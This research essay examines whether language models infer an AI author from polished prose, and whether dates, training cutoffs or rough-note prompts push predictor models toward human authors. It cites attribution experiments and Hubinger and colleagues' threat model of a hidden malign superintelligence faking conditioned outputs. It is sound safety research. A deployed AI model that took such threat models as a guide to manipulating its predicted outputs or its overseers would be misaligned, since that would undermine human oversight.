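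Desai and colleagues have since tested such guesses in 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model one document at a time, with a zero-shot prompt (one without solved examples). The models had to judge separately who had come up with the ideas and who had written the prose, quote evidence, and estimate AI's share of each from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a share of at least 0.5 as a verdict of AI.

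All 72 models judged a sample of 860 documents. People had written 229 of these without AI, and AI had produced 287 entirely. In another 294, AI had written or edited the prose but the ideas were a person's, and in 50 a person had written up an AI's ideas. The accuracies below give these four groups equal weight:

| Model | Released | Prose correct | Ideas correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
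| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best with downloadable weights) | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

Random guessing would get both labels right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance. The improvement since then closely follows general capability. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.94.

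Newer models have also trained on more AI text, so that correlation doesn't show that capability alone is responsible. Desai and colleagues think this exposure probably helps, and cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026. Some of their other results also suggest this. When asked which model had written a text, Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It also recognized texts from Anthropic, its own developer, no more reliably than texts from OpenAI or Google. If the skill came from special access to its own style, it should have done better on Anthropic's.

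The best models also rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Across 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed the prose to AI in one case and the ideas in none. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly attributed the prose to AI in 0.1% of them. Error rates may be higher on newer text. Four leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of 812 news articles from November 2026 that Pangram's detector had labeled human, although AI may have written some of those articles.

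### Whether the models go by polish

The low false positive rates are good evidence that polish isn't the main clue. Opus 5.5 recognized the prose of 98.6% of the fully AI-written documents, and it gave the AI label about 1,000 times as often to AI prose as to human prose. Polish alone could produce a ratio that high only if no more than one human text in 1,000 were polished. The human documents included news, books and research papers, many of which must have been edited. The models evidently don't treat polish as sufficient and must be using other features.

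Polish could still be a minor clue, and the models' explanations might show whether it is. Desai and colleagues collected explanations from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for 2,432 documents and grouped the evidence into 119 features of prose and 132 of ideas. They compared some of these features with earlier research on AI writing. Hedging and diplomatic softening pointed to AI prose, openly stated morals to AI ideas, and precise factual detail to human ideas. The comparison doesn't give the frequency of each feature, so it doesn't show how often the models mentioned errors, fluency or polish.

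In one example in the paper, a person had written up an AI's plot about a lantern and a firefly, and Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI and the prose to a person. The deciding evidence for the prose was its "ungrammatical slips", such as "mistook greatness with size". Desai and colleagues do not list the opposite inference, from flawless grammar to an AI author, among the matches with earlier research. A well-calibrated reader should behave roughly this way, since errors are stronger evidence of a human author than their absence is of an AI one.

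A model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date as evidence that a text predated AI writing, but replacing the years in the texts hardly changed its verdicts. The same could be true of grammatical slips. One could test this by correcting only the errors in human texts and seeing whether the verdicts change.

Separate labels for the source of the ideas and the source of the prose are useful because the safety worry is mostly about where the ideas come from. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to the person 99% of the time, so AI wording need not lead a model to infer that the ideas also came from AI.

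But this result depends heavily on the prompt. Desai and colleagues tried four versions on GPT-6.1 Sol and about 5,500 documents:

| Prompt | Ideas correctly credited to a person, in texts with AI prose |
|---|---|
| Bare question | 64.2% |
| With definitions of ideas and prose | 84.2% |
| With structured reasoning before the verdict | 94.8% |
| Final version, asking about prose and ideas together | 96.7% |

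When asked the bare question, the model often inferred from AI prose that the ideas were also AI's, and it made this error on more than a third of these texts. It may have partly misunderstood what "ideas" meant, because adding definitions removed more than half of the errors. A model predicting the next word in the middle of a text gets no definitions and no instruction to weigh the evidence first, so its implicit guess may be closer to the answer to the bare question.

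### What base models recognize

All of these models were post-trained assistants answering a question, whereas a model predicting text would have to infer an AI author without being asked. Post-training could also have taught the assistants things about AI prose that they did not learn from predicting web text. Tests on base models avoid this second problem.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared the base and chat versions of a small model from Meta. They had the model write its own versions of texts from four human-written collections, including news summaries and Reddit posts, then showed it one text at a time and asked whether it was the author. They counted the model as correct if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one.

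The base model was at chance on all four collections, with scores from 48.5% to 50.3%. The chat model scored between 57% and 66% on three of them and was close to chance on the fourth. Ackerman and Panickssery concluded that the chat model had probably learned during post-training what its own writing looked like.

In a version of the test that showed two texts side by side, the base model used length to tell its own text from someone else's. Its own texts were often longer, but it attributed the longer one to someone else. A predictor could fail in the same way with polish if it distinguished unusually clean texts from others but had no reason to connect them with AI.

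This result is limited evidence against the claim that predictors infer AI authors. A base model has no particular reason to treat the "you" in "Did you write this?" as referring to itself, so it might recognize a text as AI-written and still answer no. The model was also small and came out in April 2024, so most of its training text must have predated widespread AI writing. GPT-4o, a much more capable model from the same year, was close to chance in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

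A base model might also connect AI with a certain manner, such as the calm helpfulness of a chatbot, rather than with its own style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence on this by studying a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to the default assistant character. The researchers found this direction in two finished assistants, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then pushed the base versions along it while those models completed sentences describing themselves. The base models mostly described helpful kinds of people. The link between this character and being an AI seems to have formed in post-training.

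In these predictors, a helpful, well-mannered voice suggested a helpful human, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a predictor to imitate people. But both models date from mid-2024, and the 2026 web used to train a newer base model contains far more text in which the helpful voice belongs to an AI. Repeating the experiment on a recent base model would be fairly easy and would show whether the association has changed.

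Language models learn to represent an author's character early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions corresponding to four character traits in two open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. In OLMo 3, the directions were present after only 0.22% of pre-training, and they still largely worked for steering the finished assistant. Being an AI was not one of the four traits, but if models learn to represent it as early, they would have most of pre-training left to learn which kinds of prose go with it.

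Some evidence also suggests that recognizing an author and writing like one draw on the same knowledge. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each, without any samples. They then asked the model to identify the author of each imitation. Among accounts it had rated as familiar, it recognized at least one imitation for 45% of those it could identify from real comments and 4% of those it could not. The same may be true of AI authors, but the prompt in this experiment told the model whom to imitate, while a model predicting text would have to infer the author from the prose.

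### What errors in a prompt do to the continuation

A model's continuation generally resembles the text it is given in more than subject matter. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models match a text's personality and politics without being asked to. If they also match its level of correctness, they should make fewer mistakes after a clean opening than after a careless one.

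*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) studied a model with 2 billion parameters and found that an error in the existing code made the same type of error 7 to 200 times as likely in the continuation. The model may have inferred a careless programmer, or it may have copied a local pattern without inferring anything about the author. A careless programmer should also make other kinds of errors, while copying should repeat only the errors already there. The figures cover only errors of the same type, so they can't show which explanation is right.

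Some models write more cleanly than the text they continue. *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) tested two models on the same human texts, many of which had punctuation mistakes. One model made more of these mistakes than the originals, with at least one mistake in 41% of its continuations, while the other made fewer. The test used only 60 samples per model, but it suggests that how clean a continuation is depends on the model as well as the prompt.

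Clean output is poor evidence that a model is predicting an AI author. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found far fewer typos in text from GPT-2 than in human text, even though GPT-2 came out in 2019, when there was hardly any AI prose to imitate. The paper suggests that GPT-2 makes fewer typos because it assembles text from words and pieces of words, which gives it fewer chances to misspell than people have when they type one character at a time.

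This may cause a problem in long outputs. A model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it continues. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a predictor will find it easier to recognize machine-written text than to produce text that passes for human. If so, the predictor could start by imitating a person, recognize its own output as an AI's after a few paragraphs, and predict an AI from then on. They also doubt that companies would fix this during ordinary product development, since a model that imitates AI authors can still be useful. GPT-3.5's answers look like an example, since it described a human-sounding author before the essay and an AI writer after it, but the other explanations fit them too.

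A polished opening might make AI phrases more likely simply because the two occur together in the training data, without any inference about the author. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studied a comparable case, in which assistants took on traits from human characters in stories. Many of these traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, which are unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pre-training. For someone who wants human ideas from a predictor, an association between clean prose and a few stock phrases would be harmless, but an inference that an AI is writing could change the content as well.

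### An experiment on base models

The most direct test would give base models the same passages with and without errors, and measure both their guess about the author and their continuation. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect passages that people wrote before 2020 and never published, so that no model can recall the author. None of the passages should be about AI.
2. They prepare a clean version and a flawed version of each. Human editors should make the corrections, because an AI editor might add AI mannerisms.
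3. They give both versions to base models whose training data ended before 2022 and to others whose data ended in 2025 or 2026.
4. After each passage they add "This article was written by" and record the probability that the next words name an AI.
5. Separately, they have each model continue each passage many times and compare the results.

Researchers could use the unedited and professionally edited documents that Park and colleagues collected for the second step, provided they include only those from before ChatGPT's release. Professional editors do more than correct errors, so the experiment should also include clean passages to which the researchers have added only typos.

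The probability of an AI byline will probably be tiny in every version, because most AI-written pages carry a person's name or no name. If only one AI text in 1,000 carries an AI byline, a predictor that assigns a 70% probability to an AI author should assign a 0.07% probability to an AI byline. The useful measure is how much this probability rises when the errors are removed. If clean and flawed AI texts are equally likely to carry an AI byline, its probability should rise by the same factor as the probability of an AI author.

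The rough estimates given earlier for different settings, which assume that AI wrote a third of the texts, lead to these predictions for a well-calibrated predictor:

| Setting | Chance of an AI author, flawed version | Chance of an AI author, clean version | Expected rise in AI bylines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual writing | 3% | 70% | 23 times |
| News | 11% | 37% | 3.4 times |
| Edited books | 33% | 33% | None |

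The order of the rows is a safer prediction than the sizes. An older model should show little effect. The online profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied predate ChatGPT, and removing their grammatical problems would raise the chance of an AI author only from 43% to 51%. If older models showed as large a rise as recent ones, they could not have learned to link polish with AI from the AI prose that has spread since 2022. They might have learned it from science fiction about flawless machines.

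The researchers should count features in the continuations that distinguish AI text from equally clean human text, such as AI vocabulary or phrases in which chatbots describe themselves. Measuring cleanness would not help, because a clean opening should lead to clean prose whoever the author is. They could also repeat the test with a credible human byline. If the AI features became rarer, the model had probably been inferring an author, but if they stayed just as common, simple association would be the better explanation.

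Recent base models are usually larger and better trained than old ones, which could also explain a difference between them. The cleanest comparison would be between two otherwise identical models trained on recent web text, with a detector used to remove as much AI text as possible from one model's training data. Trying out this method with Hugging Face's small models, each trained on a single web snapshot, would take little compute. But they may be too small to show the effect, since Desai and colleagues found that recognition depends strongly on capability.

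Hubinger and colleagues listed several related experiments as open problems. In one, a model sees an expert's and an amateur's attempt at the same task and guesses whether a human or an AI produced each. The researchers then check whether the guesses follow the actual strengths of people and AI systems at that task. Adding the test of errors, so that the model also sees expert work full of typos and amateur work in perfect prose, would separate the effect of polish from that of the quality of ideas. If only the typos affected its guesses, a person could submit an expert argument in rough prose and still get a human continuation, but adding typos would have little effect if the quality of the argument mattered more.

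Hubinger and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't depend on bylines. Developers could label the identifiable AI text in a training corpus, and researchers could then have the trained model predict the label. For dates and web addresses, they suggest placing such labels at random points within documents, so that a model learns to supply one anywhere in a text. If AI authorship were labelled this way, researchers could check the model's prediction after every paragraph of its own output and see whether the predicted author shifts from human to AI.

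## Whether a date changes the author a model infers

If polished prose makes a predictor suspect an AI author, an early date should reduce the suspicion, because hardly anyone was publishing AI-written essays in 2015. Dated conditioning means conditioning on a date, usually one from before AI writing was common, to make a human author more likely. It has three forms:

- A user writes the date into the prompt, for example at the top of a page.
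- Developers attach a date, and perhaps a web address, to each document throughout training, and users later supply the tag they want.
- Developers train the model only on text from before a cutoff.

A predictor can easily discount a date in a prompt. A date tag is stronger evidence if such tags were accurate throughout training. A training cutoff doesn't depend on the predictor accepting a date, because it wasn't trained on any later text.

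### The case for predicting the past

Hubinger and colleagues consider predicting the past mainly as a protection against very capable AI authors. They worry that a malign superintelligence might already exist without the public knowing, and that it could fake anything a user conditions on. The probability the predictor assigns to this limits how unlikely a user's condition can safely be.

Suppose the predictor puts the chance of a hidden superintelligence at 1%, and the chance that people would honestly produce the requested work at 0.1%. If the superintelligence would certainly fake such work, it is about ten times as likely to be the source as honest people are. Adding conditions doesn't help, since the superintelligence could fake those too. But if the request were for work from an earlier year, for which the predictor puts the chance of a hidden superintelligence at one in a million,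 honest people would be 1,000 times as likely to be the source. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers in an earlier year had less to build on and were less likely to produce the work.

The simplest version is to train only on old data. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to make the model less competitive, since it can't use recent data and can answer fewer useful requests. They suggest that developers could partly offset the lack of recent data by assembling datasets now that are rich enough to stay useful for years.

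Alternatively, developers could train on everything and ask only about the past. This keeps all the data, but a request can contradict it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a nuclear war in 2020, which conflicts with the training data of a model trained on text up to 2022. The model might infer that the text is fiction, or that a superintelligence had manipulated the past. A complete solution to AI alignment dated 2015 would also contradict the data, because later papers treat alignment as unsolved. An ordinary essay dated 2015 would not, since people wrote many essays that year that few others read. Dates should therefore be most believable for modest requests, where a superintelligent author would also be least dangerous.

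### How models react to the years in a text

Hubinger and colleagues ran early tests of whether a date affects how a model judges a document. They showed a version of GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether the articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even if nothing else in the text indicated when they were written.

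The judgments were erratic, however. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterms when it was dated to years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues treat the results as preliminary and only weakly believe that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. The tests are also weak evidence about AI authorship, since a model that calls an article inauthentic may be attributing it to a novelist or a human hoaxer. And the suspicious dates were in the model's future, whereas dated conditioning uses past dates.

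Desai and colleagues ran a more careful test with the 190 documents in their sample that mentioned a year. People wrote 76 of these without AI, AI produced 40 entirely, and the other 74 combined human ideas with AI prose. They changed every year to 2026, except in web addresses and paper identifiers, and had four models judge the ideas and prose of both versions. They also ran the unchanged documents twice to see how often a verdict changes by chance.

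| Model | Idea verdicts changed by new years | Idea verdicts changed by a rerun | Prose verdicts changed by new years | Prose verdicts changed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the first three models, changing the years made no more difference than rerunning the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, changed 29 verdicts on ideas from human to AI and one from AI to human. Most of these changes were mistakes, and its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

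Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this difference, since a model that can infer less from the prose should rely more on the base rate of AI text in a given year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly attributed the prose of about 2% of human-written English documents to AI, compared with 0.1% for Opus 5.5. A model that is worse at recognizing AI text may therefore be easier to steer with a date.

Another of their results seems to show that dates do mislead strong models. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. When it used this argument for AI prose built on human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The model may have relied on the date and therefore overlooked the AI wording.

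But the date may not have caused the errors. Many of these texts are human documents that an AI edited, sometimes very lightly, and they can look human whatever their date. The model may have judged them human from the prose and then cited the date in support. The test with changed years favors this explanation. Opus 5.5 misjudged the prose of 18 of the 190 original documents, probably in most cases by taking AI prose for human. If the dates had caused many of those errors, changing the dates to 2026 should have corrected many of them, but only one prose verdict changed to AI, and three changed to human.

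So the printed year seems to have little effect on how the best models judge a complete document. The period a text appears to come from could still have an effect, because an article about the 2016 Olympics has many clues to its age besides the printed year. The researchers also changed years only to 2026, whereas dated conditioning depends on the opposite change. A useful follow-up would put 2015 on the 40 fully AI-written documents and count how many verdicts change to human.

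### Telling a model to act as if it were earlier

A user can also tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Researchers who use models for forecasting have tested this to see whether a model can predict a past event without remembering the outcome. Their tests measure leaks of later knowledge, not authorship, but a leak can affect which author the model infers because it shows the model that the date is wrong.

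Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried such instructions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They used three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Meanings that changed | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

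A model with no information from after 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them came later. The models usually still answered 2021 to questions of this kind. The 70% for word meanings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Gao and colleagues counted a success if the new definition was relatively closer to the old meaning than the model's usual definition was. Random rewording could therefore succeed about half the time.

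Models trained to reason before answering did better on questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the wording of the instruction. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may be partly due to missing dates in the models' training data.

A year later, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the results in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* by having the model first restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up the later events it was supposed to ignore. This need not conflict with the good results for reasoning models, since those models have had extensive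 training in reasoning, while GPT-4o only had a sentence added to its prompt.

These success rates depend heavily on how researchers build the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the consequence questions in the earlier study and 57% in the later one, which used a filtered set of questions. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs at or before the year of each event. The correct answer was always no. The model answered correctly 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with the improved one, so even on this direct test it revealed later knowledge at least one time in ten.

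*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models can't reliably tell when their own knowledge dates from. It proposes a separate program that checks each claim in an answer and has the model rewrite any that depend on later information. That could remove anachronistic facts from a predictor's output, but it would leave the style unchanged.

Anachronisms are a particular problem in long outputs. Suppose a predictor continues a page dated 2018 and writes that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021. The best explanation is now that someone wrote the page after 2021. The 2018 date is then no longer evidence against an AI author, and the predictor might infer a different author for the rest of the text.

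An instruction is also a strange way to ask for a human author. One of the prompts that Asai and colleagues describe tells the model to assume it is an AI with a certain knowledge cutoff, which directly specifies an AI author. A date at the top of an article leaves open whether the author is a human or an AI, but it may not affect the writing much. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models usually give the stated year when asked what year it is, but seldom change their verb tenses to match.

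### Attaching dates during training

Hubinger and colleagues prefer tags that give each training document's date and web address. With enough correctly tagged documents, a predictor could learn that text tagged 2015 was written in 2015, and so almost never by an AI. They recommend that developers commit to training only on genuine tags and make this as clear to the model as possible. Users could then write prompts with tags for documents that don't exist. These false tags should do no harm if the model has learned only how its training data were collected. But a model that has also learned that people can invent tags may still infer that the text is a prompt.

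Very few experiments have tested date tags. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dhingra and colleagues in which supplying timestamps improved a model's recall of facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues' experiments with web addresses also suggest that models use tags effectively. Nobody seems to have tested whether a date tag changes a model's guess about whether an AI wrote the text.

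The main practical problem is finding accurate dates. Only 10% to 15% of the pages that Pew Research Center sampled had a publication date, so developers who wanted to tag every page would have to estimate the missing dates or use the crawl date (when the archive captured the page), which can be many years after publication.

A page can also have a correct publication date but contain text written later. A site owner can rewrite a 2015 article with AI in 2025 and leave the original date in place. Desai and colleagues, for example, had to exclude old pages that had AI summaries added later. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* cites research showing that unreliable metadata also lets later material get past date filters in search tools.

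A predictor trained on misdated pages will learn that some dates are wrong. Suppose developers tag each page with its stated date, and some pages tagged 2015 contain AI text from 2025. The predictor should then learn that AI-style prose tagged 2015 may be misdated AI text. Adding more tags of the same quality would only improve its estimate of the error rate.

Crawl dates are better for ruling out AI authors but worse for determining when a text was written. A page that Common Crawl captured in 2015 can't contain wording added in 2025, because the archive stores a copy of the page as it was. The archive goes back to 2008, so it has well over ten years of captures from before ChatGPT. A predictor trained with accurate crawl dates would have had almost no AI prose tagged 2015 in its training data. Recent crawl dates are much less informative about a text's age, because the archive keeps capturing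 old pages that are still online.

Developers would still have to stop the predictor from treating a tag as something a user invented. Published experiments don't show whether training on genuine tags achieves this.

### Models trained only on old text

A training cutoff avoids the question of whether a model treats a stated date as true. The most extreme examples are models trained on historical books. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The corpus has 54 billion tokens, about 98% of them from a Harvard Library collection. The paper compares TypewriterLM with other models, including Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text from before 1931.

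A test for leaks asked the models about 1,744 historical events that a modern model could describe and date correctly. The version of TypewriterLM with the most instruction training correctly described and dated one of the 1,168 events after its cutoff (0.1%). Ignoring dates, it described 0.6% correctly. Talkie-1930 scored 0.0% and 0.9%, respectively, on events after its own cutoff, although it can correctly name the US president in 1936.

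These rates are low partly because the models recall few events even from the periods they were trained on. TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 6.2% of the events from before 1913, or 20.3% under the looser standard. If it recalls leaked events as often as those earlier ones, its corpus may cover roughly 1% to 3% of the later events. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents.

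Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in the library's dates. For journals and other series, the catalog can give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for pre-1914 text. A revised web page that keeps its original date has the same kind of error. Other leaks come from marks that libraries and scanning companies add to old books.

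The models also lose a lot of ability, as the scores below show. The last two columns give scores on a test of common sense about everyday activities, the first with its modern wording and the second with a subset of the questions rewritten in the style of around 1800.

| Model | Parameters | Latest text | Easy school science | Everyday questions, modern wording | Everyday questions, old wording |
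|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. Qwen3-4B beats Talkie-1930 by 15 points in modern wording but by less than 2 points in old wording. The rest probably comes more from the amount of data than from its age, because there are far fewer digitized old books than web pages.

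Excluding AI text only requires a cutoff around 2022, not 1913, and that leaves many trillions of tokens of web text, so it should hurt a model much less than these figures suggest. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models for forecasting research, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. It describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what can be forecast. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models in such families with yearly cutoffs have only 4 billion parameters, so they don't show what a full-size model with a 2022 cutoff could do.

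A fixed cutoff also becomes a bigger drawback over time. Thomas and colleagues trained small models on text from single crawl years and tested them on text from other years. Predictions were worse when the years were further apart, and the decline was larger when models trained on older text predicted newer text than the other way round. A predictor with a 2022 cutoff would be worse at predicting text on current subjects and would have no information about later AI systems. This would seriously limit its use for AI safety research, the work that Hubinger and colleagues most want from a predictor.

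A model pre-trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still learn from later text in post-training, because developers normally teach it to follow instructions with examples written recently by people or modern models. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring every example response to use only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words, but Claude Opus wrote the instructions for their first 1,000 examples. Leaving out post-training would make the model much less useful. As a base model, Talkie-1930 correctly described and dated 2.9% of the events from before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% after instruction training.

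A model with a training cutoff before ChatGPT can still infer an AI author. The version of GPT-3.5 that named "an AI writer" as the author of its own essay came out before ChatGPT. Text up to 2021 includes writing about AI and about programs that write, so a model trained on it can still predict an AI author if the prompt suggests one, but it would have little reason to take clean prose as a sign of one.

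### AI-style prose dated 2015

Suppose a predictor receives half an essay that reads like the work of a 2026 chatbot but has "2015" at the top. This could easily happen if the user had an AI draft the opening, or if the predictor wrote part of the essay itself and its output has started to look like AI text. The main explanations lead to different continuations:

| Explanation | What would make it more likely | What comes next |
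|---|---|---|
| The date is wrong | Mentions of later events, or a site with careless dates | Text by a recent author, quite possibly an AI |
| Someone edited an old page | Facts and opinions that fit 2015, in wording that does not | A person's ideas in AI wording, or a passage that an AI added |
| The text is a prompt | A very unlikely claim for 2015, or details that seem designed to get an answer | The rest of the prompt, or a model's reply to it |
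| A person in 2015 happened to write this way | Nothing out of place except the style | More of that person's essay |

If polish is the only unusual feature of a text dated 2015, a model should find a human author much more likely than an AI one. Many people and publications produced clean prose that year, so there is no need to assume the date is mistaken or forged. A few AI mannerisms shouldn't change this much either, since models learned those habits from human writing.

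A text full of such mannerisms is much harder to explain. Few people in 2015 would have used all of them as often as a chatbot does, while wrong dates and revised pages are fairly common. The best models can recognize AI prose with very few false alarms, so they may treat a mistaken date as more likely than such an unusual writer. The results with changed years fit this expectation, but they come from assistants that researchers asked to judge a whole text. The date might have a different effect on a model that is continuing half an essay.

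AI editing would be the least worrying of the explanations that involve AI. If a person had the ideas in 2015 and an AI only reworded them, the continuation should still contain that person's ideas. But if the predictor infers that the AI also extended the article, the new ideas could be the AI's, and the page may not show where the person's part ends.

If the text is a prompt, its date doesn't show who wrote what follows. Hubinger and colleagues expect training data to contain many prompts paired with models' outputs, so a predictor that identifies the text as a prompt could continue with a model's reply. Making the request more elaborate could increase this risk, because an invented page with a date, a byline and several endorsements may look more like a prompt than a plain page does. Hubinger and colleagues also warn against having an AI write a realistic-looking page to condition on,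 since the predictor might identify the page as that AI's work and start predicting that AI's output.

Which explanations remain possible depends on how the date enters the model. A date typed into a prompt leaves all four explanations open. An accurate crawl-date tag rules out wrong dates and later edits if the predictor treats the tag as reliable, but the user could still have made up the whole page. A predictor with a 2021 training cutoff would have no examples of a 2026 chatbot's style, so it would probably attribute the text to an oddly repetitive human.

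## What polish and date imply for requests to a predictor

Someone who wants human ideas from a predictor can choose the request's polish, apparent source and date. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much each choice matters. It multiplies the odds of an AI author by the likelihood ratio of clean prose.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 80% of AI texts and 20% of human texts contain no errors, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. At the 24% base rate that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web, the odds of AI authorship start at 24:76, or 0.32. Error-free prose raises them to 1.26, a 56% chance of an AI author.

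| Situation | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an AI author if the text is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text in August 2026 | 24% | 4 | 56% |
| Half of all texts are AI-written | 50% | 4 | 80% |
| AI text is rare | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| Trusted date before 2022 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Date before 2022, wrong 5% of the time | 2.6% | 4 | 10% |
| Copyedited venue | 24% | 1.14 | 27% |

The row with the unreliable date assumes that AI wrote half of the misdated texts, so the base rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%. The last row assumes that 70% of human texts are error-free after copyediting.

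If clean prose has a likelihood ratio of $L$, it takes a request past the human boundary when the base rate is above $1/(1+L)$, which is 20% here. This can happen even when the ideas are well within human ability. For example, at a base rate of 24%, a clean but ordinary essay on school funding would be past the boundary, even though thousands of people could have written it.

The 24% also includes AI-edited pages. If a third of those pages were human drafts that an AI had corrected, and they were as clean as the other two thirds, the chance that an AI had supplied the ideas would be 37% instead of 56%.

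### How closely models follow the arithmetic

These figures describe an ideal predictor, and actual models can deviate from them a lot. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. In one experiment, the prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16 for every text.

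The base models typically multiplied the odds by only 1.2 to 4, depending on the model. Five of the six post-trained versions overreacted, multiplying the odds by 39 to more than 50,000. On a logarithmic scale, the base models made 6% to 51% of the correct adjustment. If a base model reacted as weakly to a trusted date before 2022, it would still give a clean text a 6% to 47% chance of having an AI author, instead of 0.4%.

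That may be too pessimistic. The base models' answers also varied little across texts, so the models may have been answering cautiously in general rather than ignoring the base rate. They were also small and were answering a direct question instead of continuing a text.

The likelihood ratio that a model uses can be wrong too. Laubrock tested models on chat messages that students had written for the study and on AI versions of them, all cut to 25 words. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI, although the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' did. Perfect capitalization, which is part of polish, barely distinguished the two groups and barely affected the models' answers. For models like these, a formal tone might be a stronger sign of AI authorship than an absence of mistakes.

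### Rough notes, edited venues and dates

The simplest remedy for suspicious polish is to ask for something unpolished, such as an expert's working notes. Under the assumptions above, a text with errors is four times as common among human texts as among AI texts, so the chance of an AI author falls to 7%. Naming a venue with human editors, or adding an early date, affects different parts of the calculation:

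| Request | Chance of an AI author | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no other changes | 56% | None | Polish counts as evidence of AI |
| Rough notes | 7% | Someone has to tidy the result | People also ask AIs to write roughly |
| Clean text from an edited venue | 27% | The output has to suit the venue | The base rate still counts in full |
| Clean text dated before 2022 | 0.4% to 10% | No later knowledge | A few wrong dates undo most of the benefit |

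A separate model can easily correct the grammar of rough notes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chatbots that must not pass as people, in which one model predicts a helpful human's answer and another rewrites it so that it reads as coming from an AI. The corrected notes should not go back to the predictor, because its input would then contain clean AI-edited prose again.

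A greater risk is that a predictor may treat careless wording as evidence of a careless thinker. The code-completion tests described earlier suggest this risk, since existing errors made further errors of the same type more likely. It is probably safer to ask for abbreviated sentences and missing transitions than for mistakes, and to make the substance of the prompt as accurate as possible.

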